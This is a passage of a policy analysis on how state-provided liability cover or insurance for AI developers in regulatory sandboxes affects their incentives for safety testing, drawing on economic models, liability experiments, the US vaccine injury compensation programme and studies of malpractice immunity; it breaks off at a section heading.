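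Matching premiums to risk is harder for AI because models change quickly and there is little data on past losses. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, describes a hypothetical insurer that puts two laboratories in the same risk class, although only one runs rigorous evaluations and releases its models in stages. The safer laboratory overpays and the riskier one underpays. Both pay a substantial fee, but neither would pay less if it became safer. A state fee, such as the one Trout proposes, would have the same problem if it depended on revenue or model size. Field studies of premiums and inspections in other industries test whether insurers can do better in practice.

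### Firms that would not buy cover voluntarily

A small developer would probably refuse fairly priced cover if it had the choice. Shavell explains why with the example of an injurer who has $30,000 and faces a possible liability of $100,000. If he buys full insurance, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he could not have paid himself. For the developer with $20 million, the share is four-fifths. Without cover, it expects to lose $400,000 a year. With cover, it would pay a $1 million fee plus $600,000 for the tests. A risk-averse owner might still buy the cover, but a venture-funded start-up is unlikely to have such owners.

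Few small firms would therefore join a voluntary scheme with risk-based fees, though nearly all would join a free one. The state has to require firms to have cover before they enter the market if it wants the extra care shown in the last row of the table.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to be worthwhile when insurers can observe care. When they cannot, it may be worse than excluding firms below a minimum level of assets, because the insurance reduces the incentive to take care and the premium leaves the firm with less to lose. For example, a firm that has $100,000 and spends $10,000 on cover has only $90,000 at stake.

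Compulsory insurance also affects which firms operate. Without cover or tests, the small developer expects to pay $400,000 a year for a product expected to do $2 million of harm, so it may sell the product even if the benefits are far smaller than the harm. A full fee corrects this, but it would also exclude some developers whose products would do more good than harm, because they can't afford it. Shavell therefore finds that the best compulsory amount of cover may be less than the full harm.

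A government that wants such firms in its sandbox could subsidise the fee without weakening their incentive to take care, which depends only on how much the fee falls when a firm improves. It could charge $1.5 million without the tests and $500,000 with them, which keeps the difference at $1 million. It could also charge nothing to developers that have verifiably run the tests and refuse entry to the rest. Each free place would cost the state $1 million a year in expected damages. Developers would ignore that cost when deciding how widely to deploy, so the subsidy would increase deployment without making each deployment more dangerous.

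### When regulation already requires the precaution

If the law requires every developer to run the tests, and the rule is enforced, liability no longer affects that decision. Large, small and fully indemnified developers all spend the $600,000. Economists call a rule binding when it demands more care than firms would otherwise take.

*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) applies this idea to medicines. The FDA, the American drug regulator, requires a minimum level of safety before a drug goes on sale, and buyers learn about the risks from the trials it supervises. If the FDA requires more safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce, lawsuits raise the price without making the drug safer, and fewer patients get it. Exempting the manufacturer from liability then lowers the price without reducing safety. If the FDA requires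 less safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce, an exemption reduces both price and safety, and the net effect could be good or bad.

Philipson and colleagues limit the argument to activities that the agency actually oversees, and they would not exempt fraud. They tested the argument on the American vaccine compensation programme and found lower prices and no evidence that vaccines had become less safe.

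The model treats safety as a single level, but an AI developer takes many separate precautions, and a rule may cover only some of them. Suppose monitoring the system after release costs $300,000 a year and cuts the remaining chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, and no rule requires it. If the large developer is liable, monitoring saves it $500,000, so it pays for monitoring. With a free indemnity, it runs the compulsory tests but drops the monitoring. The small developer would save only $100,000, so it would not monitor the system in either case. Once the testing rule binds, the indemnity therefore does not change how much care the small developer takes.

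In Shavell's 1983 model, regulation leaves gaps of this kind because the regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. A firm whose product could do three times the average harm ought to take more care than the standard requires, and liability gives it a reason to. Each firm takes the level of care that the regulator requires or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher.

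Shavell shows that the best regulatory standard is lower when liability works reasonably well than when regulation is used alone. A government that takes over developers' liability should therefore tighten its rules.

AI sandboxes relax rules, so the vaccine argument gives little support to having the state cover the liability of firms in them. The argument would apply better to a sandbox in which the regulator wrote the important precautions into the test plan and checked that firms took them. A regulator able to do that could also set a risk-based fee, since both tasks require the same information.

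Regulation can also help when firms misjudge their own risks. A solvent developer that believed the tests would cut the yearly chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.25% would value them at $250,000 and skip them, even with full liability. In Shavell's model, the regulator sometimes knows something about the danger that firms do not, and a rule can then correct for their optimism.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. AI developers usually know their systems better than any regulator does, which favours liability. But the harm from the worst accidents could exceed any developer's assets, and many victims could not trace their injuries to a model, which favours regulation. Shavell concludes that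 society usually does best to use both, and that seems right for AI as well.

### How covering deployers affects developers

A state might cover only deployers, such as hospitals and banks, and leave developers' legal liability unchanged. Developers could still become less careful, because some of the pressure on them comes from their customers.

If nobody can sue the developer and a single deployer is strictly liable for the $100 million accident, the deployer would pay up to $1 million a year more for a version that had passed the tests. The developer could spend $600,000 on the tests and charge $800,000 extra, and both would be better off. Shavell's survey derives this result for consumers who risk injury from the products they buy. If they can see how risky each product is, they pay less for the dangerous ones, and sellers take the right amount of care even without liability. The same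 reasoning applies to a business customer that must pay for other people's injuries.

If the state indemnifies the deployer for free, the tested version is worth no more to the deployer than the untested one. The deployer has no financial reason to ask for test results or bargain for a warranty, and may as well buy the cheaper, untested version. The developer then loses its reason to test, even though the law on developers hasn't changed.

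How much state cover for deployers reduces the pressure on developers depends on how much pressure deployers were applying before. In Shavell's analysis, if buyers know only the average risk of all products, no seller can charge more for a safer one, and without liability sellers take no care at all. A hospital that cannot tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one will not pay more for the well-tested one, so covering the hospital's liability removes no price incentive for safety.

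Individual customers may also have too little at stake to investigate a model's safety. If 50 hospitals each faced a possible $2 million loss, instead of one deployer facing $100 million, each hospital would pay only $20,000 a year for the safer version. That would hardly cover an audit of the model, although the safer version would be worth $1 million a year to the 50 hospitals together. A purchasing group or a shared testing body could solve this problem, but free state cover would remove much of the reason to set one up.

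State cover for deployers can also reduce the number of claims that reach developers. A deployer that has paid a victim can often seek a contribution from the developer or enforce an indemnity clause in the sales contract. If the state has paid, the deployer has little reason to do either. State cover may also change whom victims sue. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* predicts that claims will move towards the companies that build large general-purpose models when the businesses using them cannot pay. It cites research by RAND, an American research institute, indicating that plaintiffs and their lawyers favour defendants with money. A state guarantee would give small deployers the money to pay, so some victims might claim against the deployer instead of the developer.

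Governments can limit both effects. Insurers that pay a claim usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever else was responsible, a practice called subrogation. A state could do the same and recover its money from a careless developer. This would deter developers only if they expected the government to sue, and a government that had created the scheme to attract AI companies might be reluctant to do so. The state could also preserve the pressure that deployers' purchasing puts on developers by making deployers bear part of each loss, or by charging them less for using a system that had passed the tests.

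### Whether cover would make firms report more incidents

A more hopeful argument is that cover could raise care indirectly. Firms may hide accidents and near misses because they fear lawsuits. If someone else paid the damages, they might report more of these events, and other firms could learn from them.

The accident model supports the first part of this argument. Suppose a victim traces the accident to the developer half the time if the developer stays silent, and every time if it reports. Under strict liability, a report then costs a solvent developer an extra $50 million in expected damages. Full cover removes that reason to stay silent, though a developer might still do so to protect its reputation.

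But a report prevents accidents only if someone acts on it. A rival may learn from it that the $600,000 tests would halve its own risk, but if the rival also has a free indemnity, running them would save it nothing. The extra reports that free cover encourages would still help where the fix costs almost nothing, where a regulator can order it, or where firms care about safety for other reasons. The memo on AI insurance also warns that the firm that had the accident may put off a patch or a recall for too long, because the insurer shares the cost of delay.

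Shared reports would have to reduce risk substantially to make up for the lost incentive. For example, suppose ten large developers each have a 1% yearly chance of an accident when they all run the tests. If a free indemnity led them all to stop, each developer's chance would double to 2%. The reports would then have to halve the risk at all ten to restore the original level of safety.

A fee that rises after each reported incident again gives firms a reason to hide incidents, and according to the memo, badly designed cost-sharing can delay reporting. The state could instead base the fee on firms' precautions and make prompt reporting a condition of cover. A solvent developer that hid an accident would then face a 50% chance of paying the whole $100 million itself, while one that reported it would pay nothing. A legislature could also encourage reporting without covering damages, by barring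 plaintiffs from using safety reports as evidence. The disclosure argument therefore supports protecting reports or attaching conditions to cover, but only weakly supports offering cover for free.

### Laboratory and survey experiments

These predictions assume that firms respond only to what they expect to pay. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption, though with ordinary people instead of companies.

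*Relative performance of liability rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2014) compared no liability, strict liability and negligence in an experiment where a firm could invest in safety to make an environmental disaster less likely. The disaster would harm third parties, the firm might be unable to compensate them fully, and the authorities could not observe its investment. An earlier version of the paper (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) reported that the two liability rules worked equally well and that both produced more safety than no liability. But participants invested much more without liability than theory predicted, and liability made much less difference than predicted. If firms behave in the same way, a free indemnity would reduce care by less than the accident model suggests.

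The firm's ability to pay made no difference to investment, as theory predicted for that experiment. This need not contradict the judgment-proof problem. In the AI example under strict liability, developers with $80 million and $100 million both buy the $600,000 tests, and only a developer with less than $60 million skips them. In *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, Jacob, Lambert and Garcia did find an effect in a laboratory experiment with two firms that jointly caused harm. Each firm could invest to reduce the harm, and participants invested too little when their firms could not pay their full share.

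Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, gave participants choices that benefited them but could impose losses on others. They compared no law, strict liability, and a negligence rule under which people paid damages only if the harm exceeded the benefit. Enforcement was either perfect or so weak that a purely selfish person would have ignored it. Perfect enforcement worked much better than no law. Even weak enforcement improved behaviour, and strict liability appeared to have a larger effect than negligence. A small deductible or a rarely enforced duty might therefore influence developers more than the expected payment implies.

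In *Laws and Norms*, participants acted as if they were weighing their own gain, after any damages, against victims' uncompensated losses. A free indemnity could therefore reduce care more than immunity would, because a developer that knows the state will pay the victim may feel less need to be careful. Under immunity, the victim gets nothing, so the developer's conscience may still restrain it. The experiment did not test state compensation, but a later one easily could.

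Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, surveyed more than 700 first-year law students, describing risky behaviours and asking how likely they would be to engage in them. They randomly assigned each student one of four versions of the survey, which differed only in the legal rules. The threat of criminal punishment greatly reduced the students' stated willingness to take risks, while the threat of a civil lawsuit had no statistically significant effect. The questions were hypothetical, so the students had no money at stake and may have given little thought to what a lawsuit would cost. A company with lawyers and an insurance budget is more likely to calculate that cost.

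None of these experiments studied people who had to answer to investors or keep up with competitors. Participants took care voluntarily, but people under that pressure might not, especially in a race to release new models. No experiment seems to have tested how AI developers respond to liability or state cover. One could randomly assign people who manage AI releases a free indemnity, one with a risk-based fee, or none, then ask them to divide a fixed budget between safety testing and faster development.

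## Vaccine safety before and after the US compensation programme

On 1 October 1988, a federal fund in the United States took over most of the liability of companies that make childhood vaccines. Tran draws on this precedent in proposing a fund for AI sandboxes. It is also about the closest historical test of how state cover affects firms, because vaccine makers faced heavy litigation before that date and few lawsuits afterwards, while the FDA continued to license their products. Two statistical studies of whether vaccines became less safe reached conflicting conclusions.

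### The lawsuits over DTP

DTP is a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Its pertussis component was made of whole killed bacteria, which often gave infants a fever and sometimes convulsions. In the early 1980s many parents sued, alleging permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court later counted nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Across all vaccines, plaintiffs claimed $3.6 billion between 1980 and 1986, according to figures that Philipson and colleagues cite.

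In 1994 the economist Richard Manning calculated how much the suits added to the price of DTP by comparing it with DT, which is essentially the same vaccine without the pertussis component. That component costs almost nothing to make. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents, and the gap hardly changed until 1982, when the suits began to multiply. At its peak in 1986, the gap was nearly 96% of the price of DTP, which means almost everything a buyer paid went towards lawsuits.

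Two of the three American makers of the DTP vaccine stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, according to the Supreme Court, which the plaintiffs' lawyer Aaron Siri quoted in Senate testimony. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. Before Congress created the compensation programme, Kitch argued in *Vaccines and Product Liability* that liability law had been disastrous for vaccines.

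A company facing claims on that scale cannot pay them all, so a further claim hardly deters it. The obvious way to reduce the risk was to leave the market, as Lederle's competitors had done. The suits were also a poor guide to making vaccines safer. Genetic research has since traced many of the alleged brain injuries to a severe form of epilepsy that the children would have developed without the vaccine. A maker could not avoid claims over those injuries by improving its vaccine, only by selling less of it. To that extent, the suits discouraged vaccine production but did not improve safety.

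Families were unhappy too. In CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, the law professor Dorit Reiss notes that most people who sued lost, and that claimants wanted an easier way to get paid. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 was a compromise between the two complaints.

### How a claim works

Suppose a toddler has a severe allergic reaction within an hour of a measles, mumps and rubella shot and is left with lasting injuries. Before her parents can sue for more than $1,000, they must file a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services. A special master, a judge-like officer of the US Court of Federal Claims, decides the petition. Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) sets out the procedure. An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon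 the symptoms must appear. If the toddler's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. If it doesn't, her parents need a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between the two. They don't have to show that anyone was at fault in either case.

The award covers medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, but not punitive damages. In 1986 Congress set the payment for a death at $250,000 and capped pain and suffering at the same amount, and it has never raised either. The fund pays the family's lawyer even if the family loses, as long as the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

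Victims probably did better than they had in court. Philipson and colleagues put the average award between 1989 and 2009 at about $1 million in 2008 dollars, compared with about $420,000 for claims paid between 1980 and 1985, though the mix of injuries may have changed. Manning had estimated that firms spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative costs for each dollar that reached a victim. The fund spent about six cents on lawyers for each dollar of compensation, not counting government staff.

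Parents can still sue the maker if they reject the special master's judgment and give up any award, or if they withdraw after 240 days without a decision. But if the maker followed the FDA's rules, the Act generally presumes that its warnings were adequate. The maker also owes nothing for side effects that were "unavoidable", a word whose meaning the Supreme Court did not settle until 2011.

### A tax that ignores each maker's record

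Makers pay for the fund through a tax on each dose, so whether the programme gives them a reason to be careful depends largely on how Congress sets that tax. *Performance of the United States Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, by Thompson, Orenstein and Hinman, traces the history of the tax. Congress first based the rates on the expected number of doses and on scientific opinion about the relative risk of each vaccine. A 1997 Act replaced them with a flat rate of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents.

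| Vaccine | Price per dose, 1988 | First tax per dose | Tax at the flat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis | $11.03 | $4.56 | $2.25 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $23.23 | $4.44 | $2.25 |
| Oral polio | $8.67 | $0.29 | $0.75 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | $0.78 | $0.06 | $1.50 |

The first tax rates roughly reflected expected liability. The tax on DTP was 76 times the tax on DT because the lawsuits had been over the pertussis component. The flat rate halved the tax on DTP and multiplied the tax on DT by 25, although neither vaccine's risk had changed in proportion.

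Even the first tax rates lacked what economists call experience rating, so a manufacturer's own injury record did not affect what it paid. A company that found a way to halve the injuries from its DTP vaccine would still have paid $4.56 a dose, the same as a competitor that had done nothing. If the tax had been proportional to each company's own risk, the improvement would have saved the company $2.28 a dose, or $11.4 million a year on sales of five million doses.

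Outsiders cannot easily compare vaccine makers either. HRSA, the health agency that administers the programme, reports doses and claims only by type of vaccine in *Data & Statistics* (2026), to keep figures for individual manufacturers and brands confidential.

The fund has had a surplus that could have paid for prevention. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2018 it took in about $324 million a year and spent about $252 million, and that its balance had passed $3.8 billion. In 1996 a federal advisory committee recommended a further five cents per vaccine component for safety research, and in 1997 it recommended spending some of the fund on safety, but neither happened.

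The programme also covers the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who give the shots. An injection too high in the arm can injure the shoulder, whichever vaccine is used. The person giving the shot can prevent this, but the vaccine's maker pays the tax, so the tax puts no pressure on that person to take more care. However, officials noticed a growing number of shoulder injuries among claims from 2006 to 2010, added the injury to the official table in 2017, and now try to teach people how to avoid it. In this case, easier compensation revealed a safety problem that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, which broadly fits the more hopeful argument about disclosure.

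### What happened to prices

Philipson and colleagues extended Manning's price comparison past 1988. Net of tax and in 2008 dollars, the price of a DTP dose fell 34%, from $11.78 in 1988 to $7.73 in 1995. The price of measles vaccine fell 31% and that of mumps vaccine 22%. The prices of DT and oral polio vaccine, which had attracted few lawsuits, held steady or rose. This difference makes it hard to attribute the declines to cheaper production or a general change in the market.

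They then estimated the combined benefit to buyers and sellers. If a price falls by a fraction z and demand has a constant elasticity ε, the proportional gain in their model is (1 − z)^(1 − ε) − 1. With z at 0.34 and ε at 1.25, the gain is about 11%. They took the elasticity from evidence on how drug sales change when patents expire. Schools require most childhood vaccines, so demand for them is surely less sensitive to price, and the 11% gain is a much less reliable estimate than the 34% price fall.

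The fall in price shows how large a cost the programme took off the makers, but not that safety held up. If the old lawsuits had been rewarding careful makers, the programme removed a large reward for care. If the suits had mostly hit careful and careless makers alike, it removed little except an obstacle to selling vaccines.

### What reports of side effects can show

Philipson and colleagues reason that vaccines already on the market probably remained as safe as before because their designs did not change, though they allow that manufacturing could have become less careful. For new vaccines, they used VAERS, a national system that has collected reports of health problems after vaccination since 1990. Manufacturers sent 42% of the reports, health care providers 30%, and state programmes, patients and others the rest. Nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the problem before a report is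 added.

One study compared five childhood vaccines introduced before the programme with eight classed as introduced after it. The older group averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 and the newer group 9.28. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study concluded that there was no evidence that vaccines had become more dangerous.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison covers only 13 vaccines and rates vary enormously within each group. The published figures are compatible with a range from about 18 fewer reports per 100,000 among the newer vaccines to about 6 more. An increase of 6 would mean the rate had worsened by nearly 40%, and this comparison could easily have missed it.

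The rates are also doubtful. They are supposed to be per dose, but Philipson and colleagues divided the reports by the number of children of the recommended age. For DTP, they counted every child up to the age of six in every year from 1990 to 2006, although doctors had largely stopped using DTP by the late 1990s. This gives DTP a rate of 4.35 reports per 100,000 and its replacement, DTaP, a rate of 8.43, so the vaccine that Philipson and colleagues call safer appears nearly twice as dangerous. If nearly all the DTP reports came in the first seven years, counting only the children of those years would raise DTP's rate to between 10 and 11, above DTaP's.

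Influenza vaccine has the opposite effect on the newer group. Its rate of 2.23 is calculated from a population of nearly 1.3 billion, which counts every child again each year, even though doctors did not routinely vaccinate healthy children against flu for most of the period. The comparison also covers only vaccines that children currently receive, so it leaves out failures such as a rotavirus vaccine that its maker withdrew in 1999 because it could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction.

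DeLong (2017), in *Is “Delitigation” Associated with a Change in Product Safety?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Using national and state-level data, she found that vaccines the FDA licensed after the Act had a significantly higher incidence of adverse events than those it licensed while consumers could still sue. She then applied an Oaxaca decomposition, which divides the difference between two groups into a part that measured characteristics can explain and a part that they can't. Her results suggested that the change in the law accounted for the difference.

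The unexplained part includes the effects of everything the researcher did not measure. Doctors tend to report more problems with a new vaccine because they are watching for them. Newer vaccines also target different diseases and age groups, and children often receive several vaccines at one visit, so one fever can count against more than one product. Breaking the data down by state adds observations but no vaccines, and the change in the law divides the vaccines into only two groups. Separating the effect of legal immunity from the effect of being new would require a much richer comparison.

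In 2019 a journal retracted a different paper by DeLong, on HPV vaccination and pregnancy, because of serious flaws in its statistical analysis. The retraction is a reason to check her work closely, but it doesn't refute this study, which should be judged on its method.

Both studies also lack data from before the programme. VAERS began in 1990, when the older vaccines had already been covered for more than a year. If immunity had made every manufacturer slightly less careful in production, old and new vaccines would both have become less safe, and comparing them would not reveal the decline. At most, the comparison can show whether companies designed vaccines differently once they expected protection from lawsuits. DeLong's result does not justify alarm on that question because it could too easily have other explanations, but Philipson and colleagues' result is too imprecise to be reassuring.

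### Why makers replaced DTP

The best-known improvement in vaccine safety of the period, the DTaP vaccine, came after the programme began. It contains purified pieces of the pertussis bacterium instead of whole cells, and causes fewer fevers and convulsions. This suggests that immunity did not remove every reason companies had to make vaccines safer.

Much of the pressure came from public health authorities. Japan suspended its whole-cell vaccine in 1975 after two infants died. Vaccination rates collapsed, and whooping cough returned and killed dozens of children. In response, Japanese scientists developed the purified vaccine, which Japan adopted in 1981. The FDA licensed a version for the later childhood doses in 1991 and for infants in 1996, after large European trials partly funded by the US National Institutes of Health. In 1997 federal vaccine advisers recommended DTaP for every dose.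 American doctors and public buyers generally follow these recommendations, so a company still selling only DTP would have lost most of its customers.

The tax appears to have played no part in the switch to the gentler design. It was the same for any vaccine with a pertussis component, so switching did not reduce a maker's tax.

Liability may still have contributed, because makers in the early 1990s remembered the lawsuits and nobody yet knew whether families who rejected an award could sue over a vaccine's design. But Japan had the purified vaccine in 1981, and American makers did not bring one to market in the next seven years, when they faced the heaviest liability in their history. That delay suggests that neither the threat of lawsuits nor its removal controlled the timing, though it does not prove that lawsuits were useless, since testing a vaccine takes years.

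Protection from lawsuits might have encouraged research by making vaccines more profitable. Finkelstein (2003), in *Health Policy and Technological Change*, studied three policies that raised the expected return on vaccines, including the 1986 liability protection. Her later published version linked the three policies to a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials. Because the other two policies increased demand for vaccines, this figure does not isolate the effect of liability protection, and more trials do not necessarily mean safer designs.

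Polio vaccine has a similar history. The oral vaccine used live virus and in rare cases paralysed the person who took it. Federal advisers moved the country to an injected vaccine that cannot cause paralysis, and Thompson and colleagues note that claims for vaccine-caused polio ended with the change. In both cases an expert body compared two products and told nearly every buyer which to choose. With DTaP, the experts also accepted a trade-off, because its protection fades faster than that of the older vaccine. The United States recorded more than 48,000 cases of whooping cough in 2012, the most in over fifty years.

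### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz received a Lederle DTP shot in 1992, when she was six months old, and began having seizures. A special master rejected her petition. Her parents then sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, arguing that the company could have sold a safer design. In February 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to two.

The case depended on the meaning of "unavoidable". The Act protects a maker from liability for side effects that were unavoidable even though it had prepared the vaccine properly and given proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a better design would have prevented it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, treated the vaccine's design as fixed when judging whether a side effect was avoidable. On his reading, a maker remains liable for contaminated batches and inadequate warnings, but nobody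 can sue it over the design.

Scalia thought Congress had replaced design suits with other pressures. *Public Law 99–660* (1986) set up a national programme whose stated aims include "optimal prevention against adverse reactions to vaccines". The law requires the government to promote vaccines with fewer side effects, and requires makers and health workers to report problems. Scalia also doubted that companies would have returned to the market if they had to both pay the tax and defend design suits. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, added that specialists at the health agencies were better placed than juries to judge a vaccine's design.

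Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, replied that none of these bodies does what a design-defect lawsuit does. The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to license, but it does not consider whether the maker could have produced a safer one, and it generally does not require makers to adopt a better design when one becomes possible. Competition is also weak, because some vaccines have only one or two producers and state laws require parents to use them. She concluded that the ruling left a "regulatory vacuum" in which nobody ensures that makers keep up with scientific advances.

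Sotomayor identified a real gap, because a company that has met the minimum standard for a licence may have little reason to spend more. The history of DTaP and polio vaccine suggests that federal advisers partly fill this gap, but they can recommend a better vaccine only once somebody has developed it. When only one company makes a vaccine against a disease, the advisers have no alternative to compare it with. No study has yet tested whether vaccine design slowed after 2011, though such a study would provide the most direct evidence on who was right.

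### Emergency products under the PREP Act

The PREP Act of 2005 gave the makers of emergency products much stronger protection. When the health secretary declares an emergency, companies that make or distribute the vaccines, drugs and devices covered by the declaration have nearly complete immunity from liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023) explains that while a declaration is in force, an injured person's only remedy is a separate fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Taxpayers finance this fund, so makers do not pay even a flat tax towards it.

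The one exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company intentionally did something wrongful, knew that it had no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was very likely. If the FDA regulates the conduct, the government must normally have taken enforcement action first. A company that carelessly failed to run a sensible test would fall far short of this definition, so the exception deters only deliberate wrongdoing.

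Victims also fare much worse than they do under the older childhood programme. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, they must file within a year of receiving the product and show that it directly caused a serious physical injury. By June 2026 the fund had decided 8,004 claims and compensated 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), whereas the older programme has compensated about half the petitions it has decided. Weak or incomplete claims must explain some of the gap, but a family with the same injury would clearly rather be in the older programme.

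Little evidence suggests that the immunity led manufacturers to make COVID-19 vaccines carelessly, but there is no comparison group of manufacturers without it. The main trials enrolled tens of thousands of people, and the FDA required about two months of safety data before authorising a vaccine. In April 2021 officials paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot among nearly seven million recipients. Regulators and the reporting system provided these checks, which would presumably have worked the same way if the manufacturers had been liable.

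### The programme in 2026

HRSA reports that the childhood programme had received about 30,000 petitions and paid out about $5.6 billion by 1 August 2026. Its figures for 2006 to 2024 show 11,050 compensated petitions for more than 5.6 billion doses. HRSA describes this as roughly one per million doses, although the rate works out at nearly two. About 60% of compensation came through settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine had caused the injury, so the payments are a poor measure of how much harm vaccines do.

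The programme has also become slow. Families filed 1,301 petitions in the year to September 2025, 62% more than ten years earlier, and more than 3,400 petitions in total were waiting for a decision. The law still allows only eight special masters. A bipartisan House bill would allow more, raise the $250,000 limits, give families five years to file instead of three, and bring COVID-19 vaccines into the programme. It would not tie the tax to a maker's safety record. Like the AI bills, it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

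Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has more immediate power over the programme because he can add injuries to the official table by regulation. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that he may add autism, although scientists have found no causal link with vaccines. Adding it could cost the fund a great deal, but would not change what makers pay unless Congress also changed the tax.

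In October 2026 Kennedy launched a department-wide effort to document health problems after vaccination. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* reports that the plans include paying doctors to file VAERS reports and making electronic health records capture suspected injuries. Better records could help researchers. But the number of reports will probably rise even if vaccine safety doesn't change, so comparing the new figures with the old ones will require a correction.

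The advisory committee that recommended DTaP is also in trouble. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members in his first year and chose replacements, many of whom shared his opposition to vaccines. In March 2026 a federal court found that he had broken the law in reshaping the committee, and its injunction has stopped the committee from meeting to make recommendations. The makers keep their immunity whether or not the bodies that were supposed to replace lawsuits are working.

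### Licensing and surveillance in place of lawsuits

The maker of the first rotavirus vaccine withdrew it in 1999, little more than a year after it went on sale. A small number of VAERS reports of a rare complication had prompted officials to investigate and then recommend that doctors stop using the vaccine. The developers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect the same complication before licensing. Fear of damages can hardly explain trials of that size, because the companies expected the compensation programme to cover injuries from the vaccines.

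Philipson and colleagues add that drug companies seldom do more safety testing than the FDA requires. This fits their argument that regulation, rather than liability, set the level of care. They accept that lawsuits may be needed where the FDA enforces its rules poorly.

The vaccine record therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a state can take over most of a firm's liability without an obvious loss of safety if a regulator tests each product before sale, monitors it afterwards, and can stop its sale. There is no evidence in the record that a flat levy keeps firms careful, and the Act's supporters never relied on it to do so.

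An AI sandbox would lack most of these conditions. A vaccine's design stays fixed for years after the FDA licenses it, while a developer may change its model every few weeks. Doctors know who has had a vaccine and when, whereas AI's part in an injury can go unnoticed. No expert committee tells every hospital which model to buy. A government could create some of these conditions for AI, starting with compulsory incident reports and approval of major updates.

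## Patient safety where doctors and hospitals are shielded from lawsuits

Philipson and colleagues had only 13 vaccines to compare. Malpractice researchers can compare millions of hospital patients, because American law shields some doctors from lawsuits completely, some partly and others hardly at all. Most studies find that weaker liability does patients little measurable harm. The main exception is a study that found injuries in hospitals rose by 10% to 15% after five states limited malpractice damages.

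### Soldiers who could not sue

In 1950 the Supreme Court barred active-duty military personnel from suing the government over injuries connected with their service, a rule known as the Feres doctrine. The rule covers negligent treatment in military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used it to study how doctors behave when patients cannot sue.

The Military Health System treats service members and their families in its own hospitals on bases, and also pays civilian hospitals to treat them. Suppose a soldier and his wife each go to a hospital with chest pain, and a doctor carelessly misses the signs of a heart attack in both. The table shows whom each of them could sue during the study period, 2003 to 2013.

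| Where the doctor works | The soldier can sue | His wife can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Military hospital on a base | Nobody | The US government |
| Civilian hospital | The doctor and the hospital | The doctor and the hospital |

Family members and retirees hurt by military doctors bring their claims against the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2021), so the doctors themselves pay no damages.

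A simple comparison of military and civilian hospitals would not isolate the effect of immunity, because the hospitals differ in other ways. *In Defense of Direct Care* found better results for adult inpatients in military hospitals, but Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found notably better results for births in civilian hospitals.

Frakes and Gruber instead compared active-duty patients with similar patients who were not on active duty, both in civilian hospitals and on base. Active-duty patients received about 3.5% more treatment in civilian hospitals and about 1.4% less on base. The difference between these gaps, 4.9 percentage points, is the estimated effect of immunity. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any general difference between the two kinds of hospital and between soldiers and other patients. The estimate could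 still be misleading if base hospitals treated soldiers differently for a reason unrelated to the law, such as pressure to get them back on duty.

Patients might also choose a hospital according to how ill they are, so the study used the closure of 15 base hospitals, which pushed people towards civilian care whatever their condition. Among people living within 40 miles of a base hospital, its closure cut the chance of inpatient treatment in a military hospital by 23%. Active-duty patients then received 3% to 4% more treatment relative to their neighbours, who could already sue before the closures.

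NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper, estimates that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5% and diagnostic testing by 22% overall, with no evidence of worse health. Frakes and Gruber conclude that doctors had been practising defensive medicine, ordering tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. LaPointe's *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%* reports that the effect was stronger in states without damage caps, which fits their explanation because a lawsuit is more threatening where awards have no limit.

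Economists count testing as a form of care, so immunity did reduce care here. The reduction matters only if the tests that were no longer done had been protecting anyone.

### How much harm the military study could have missed

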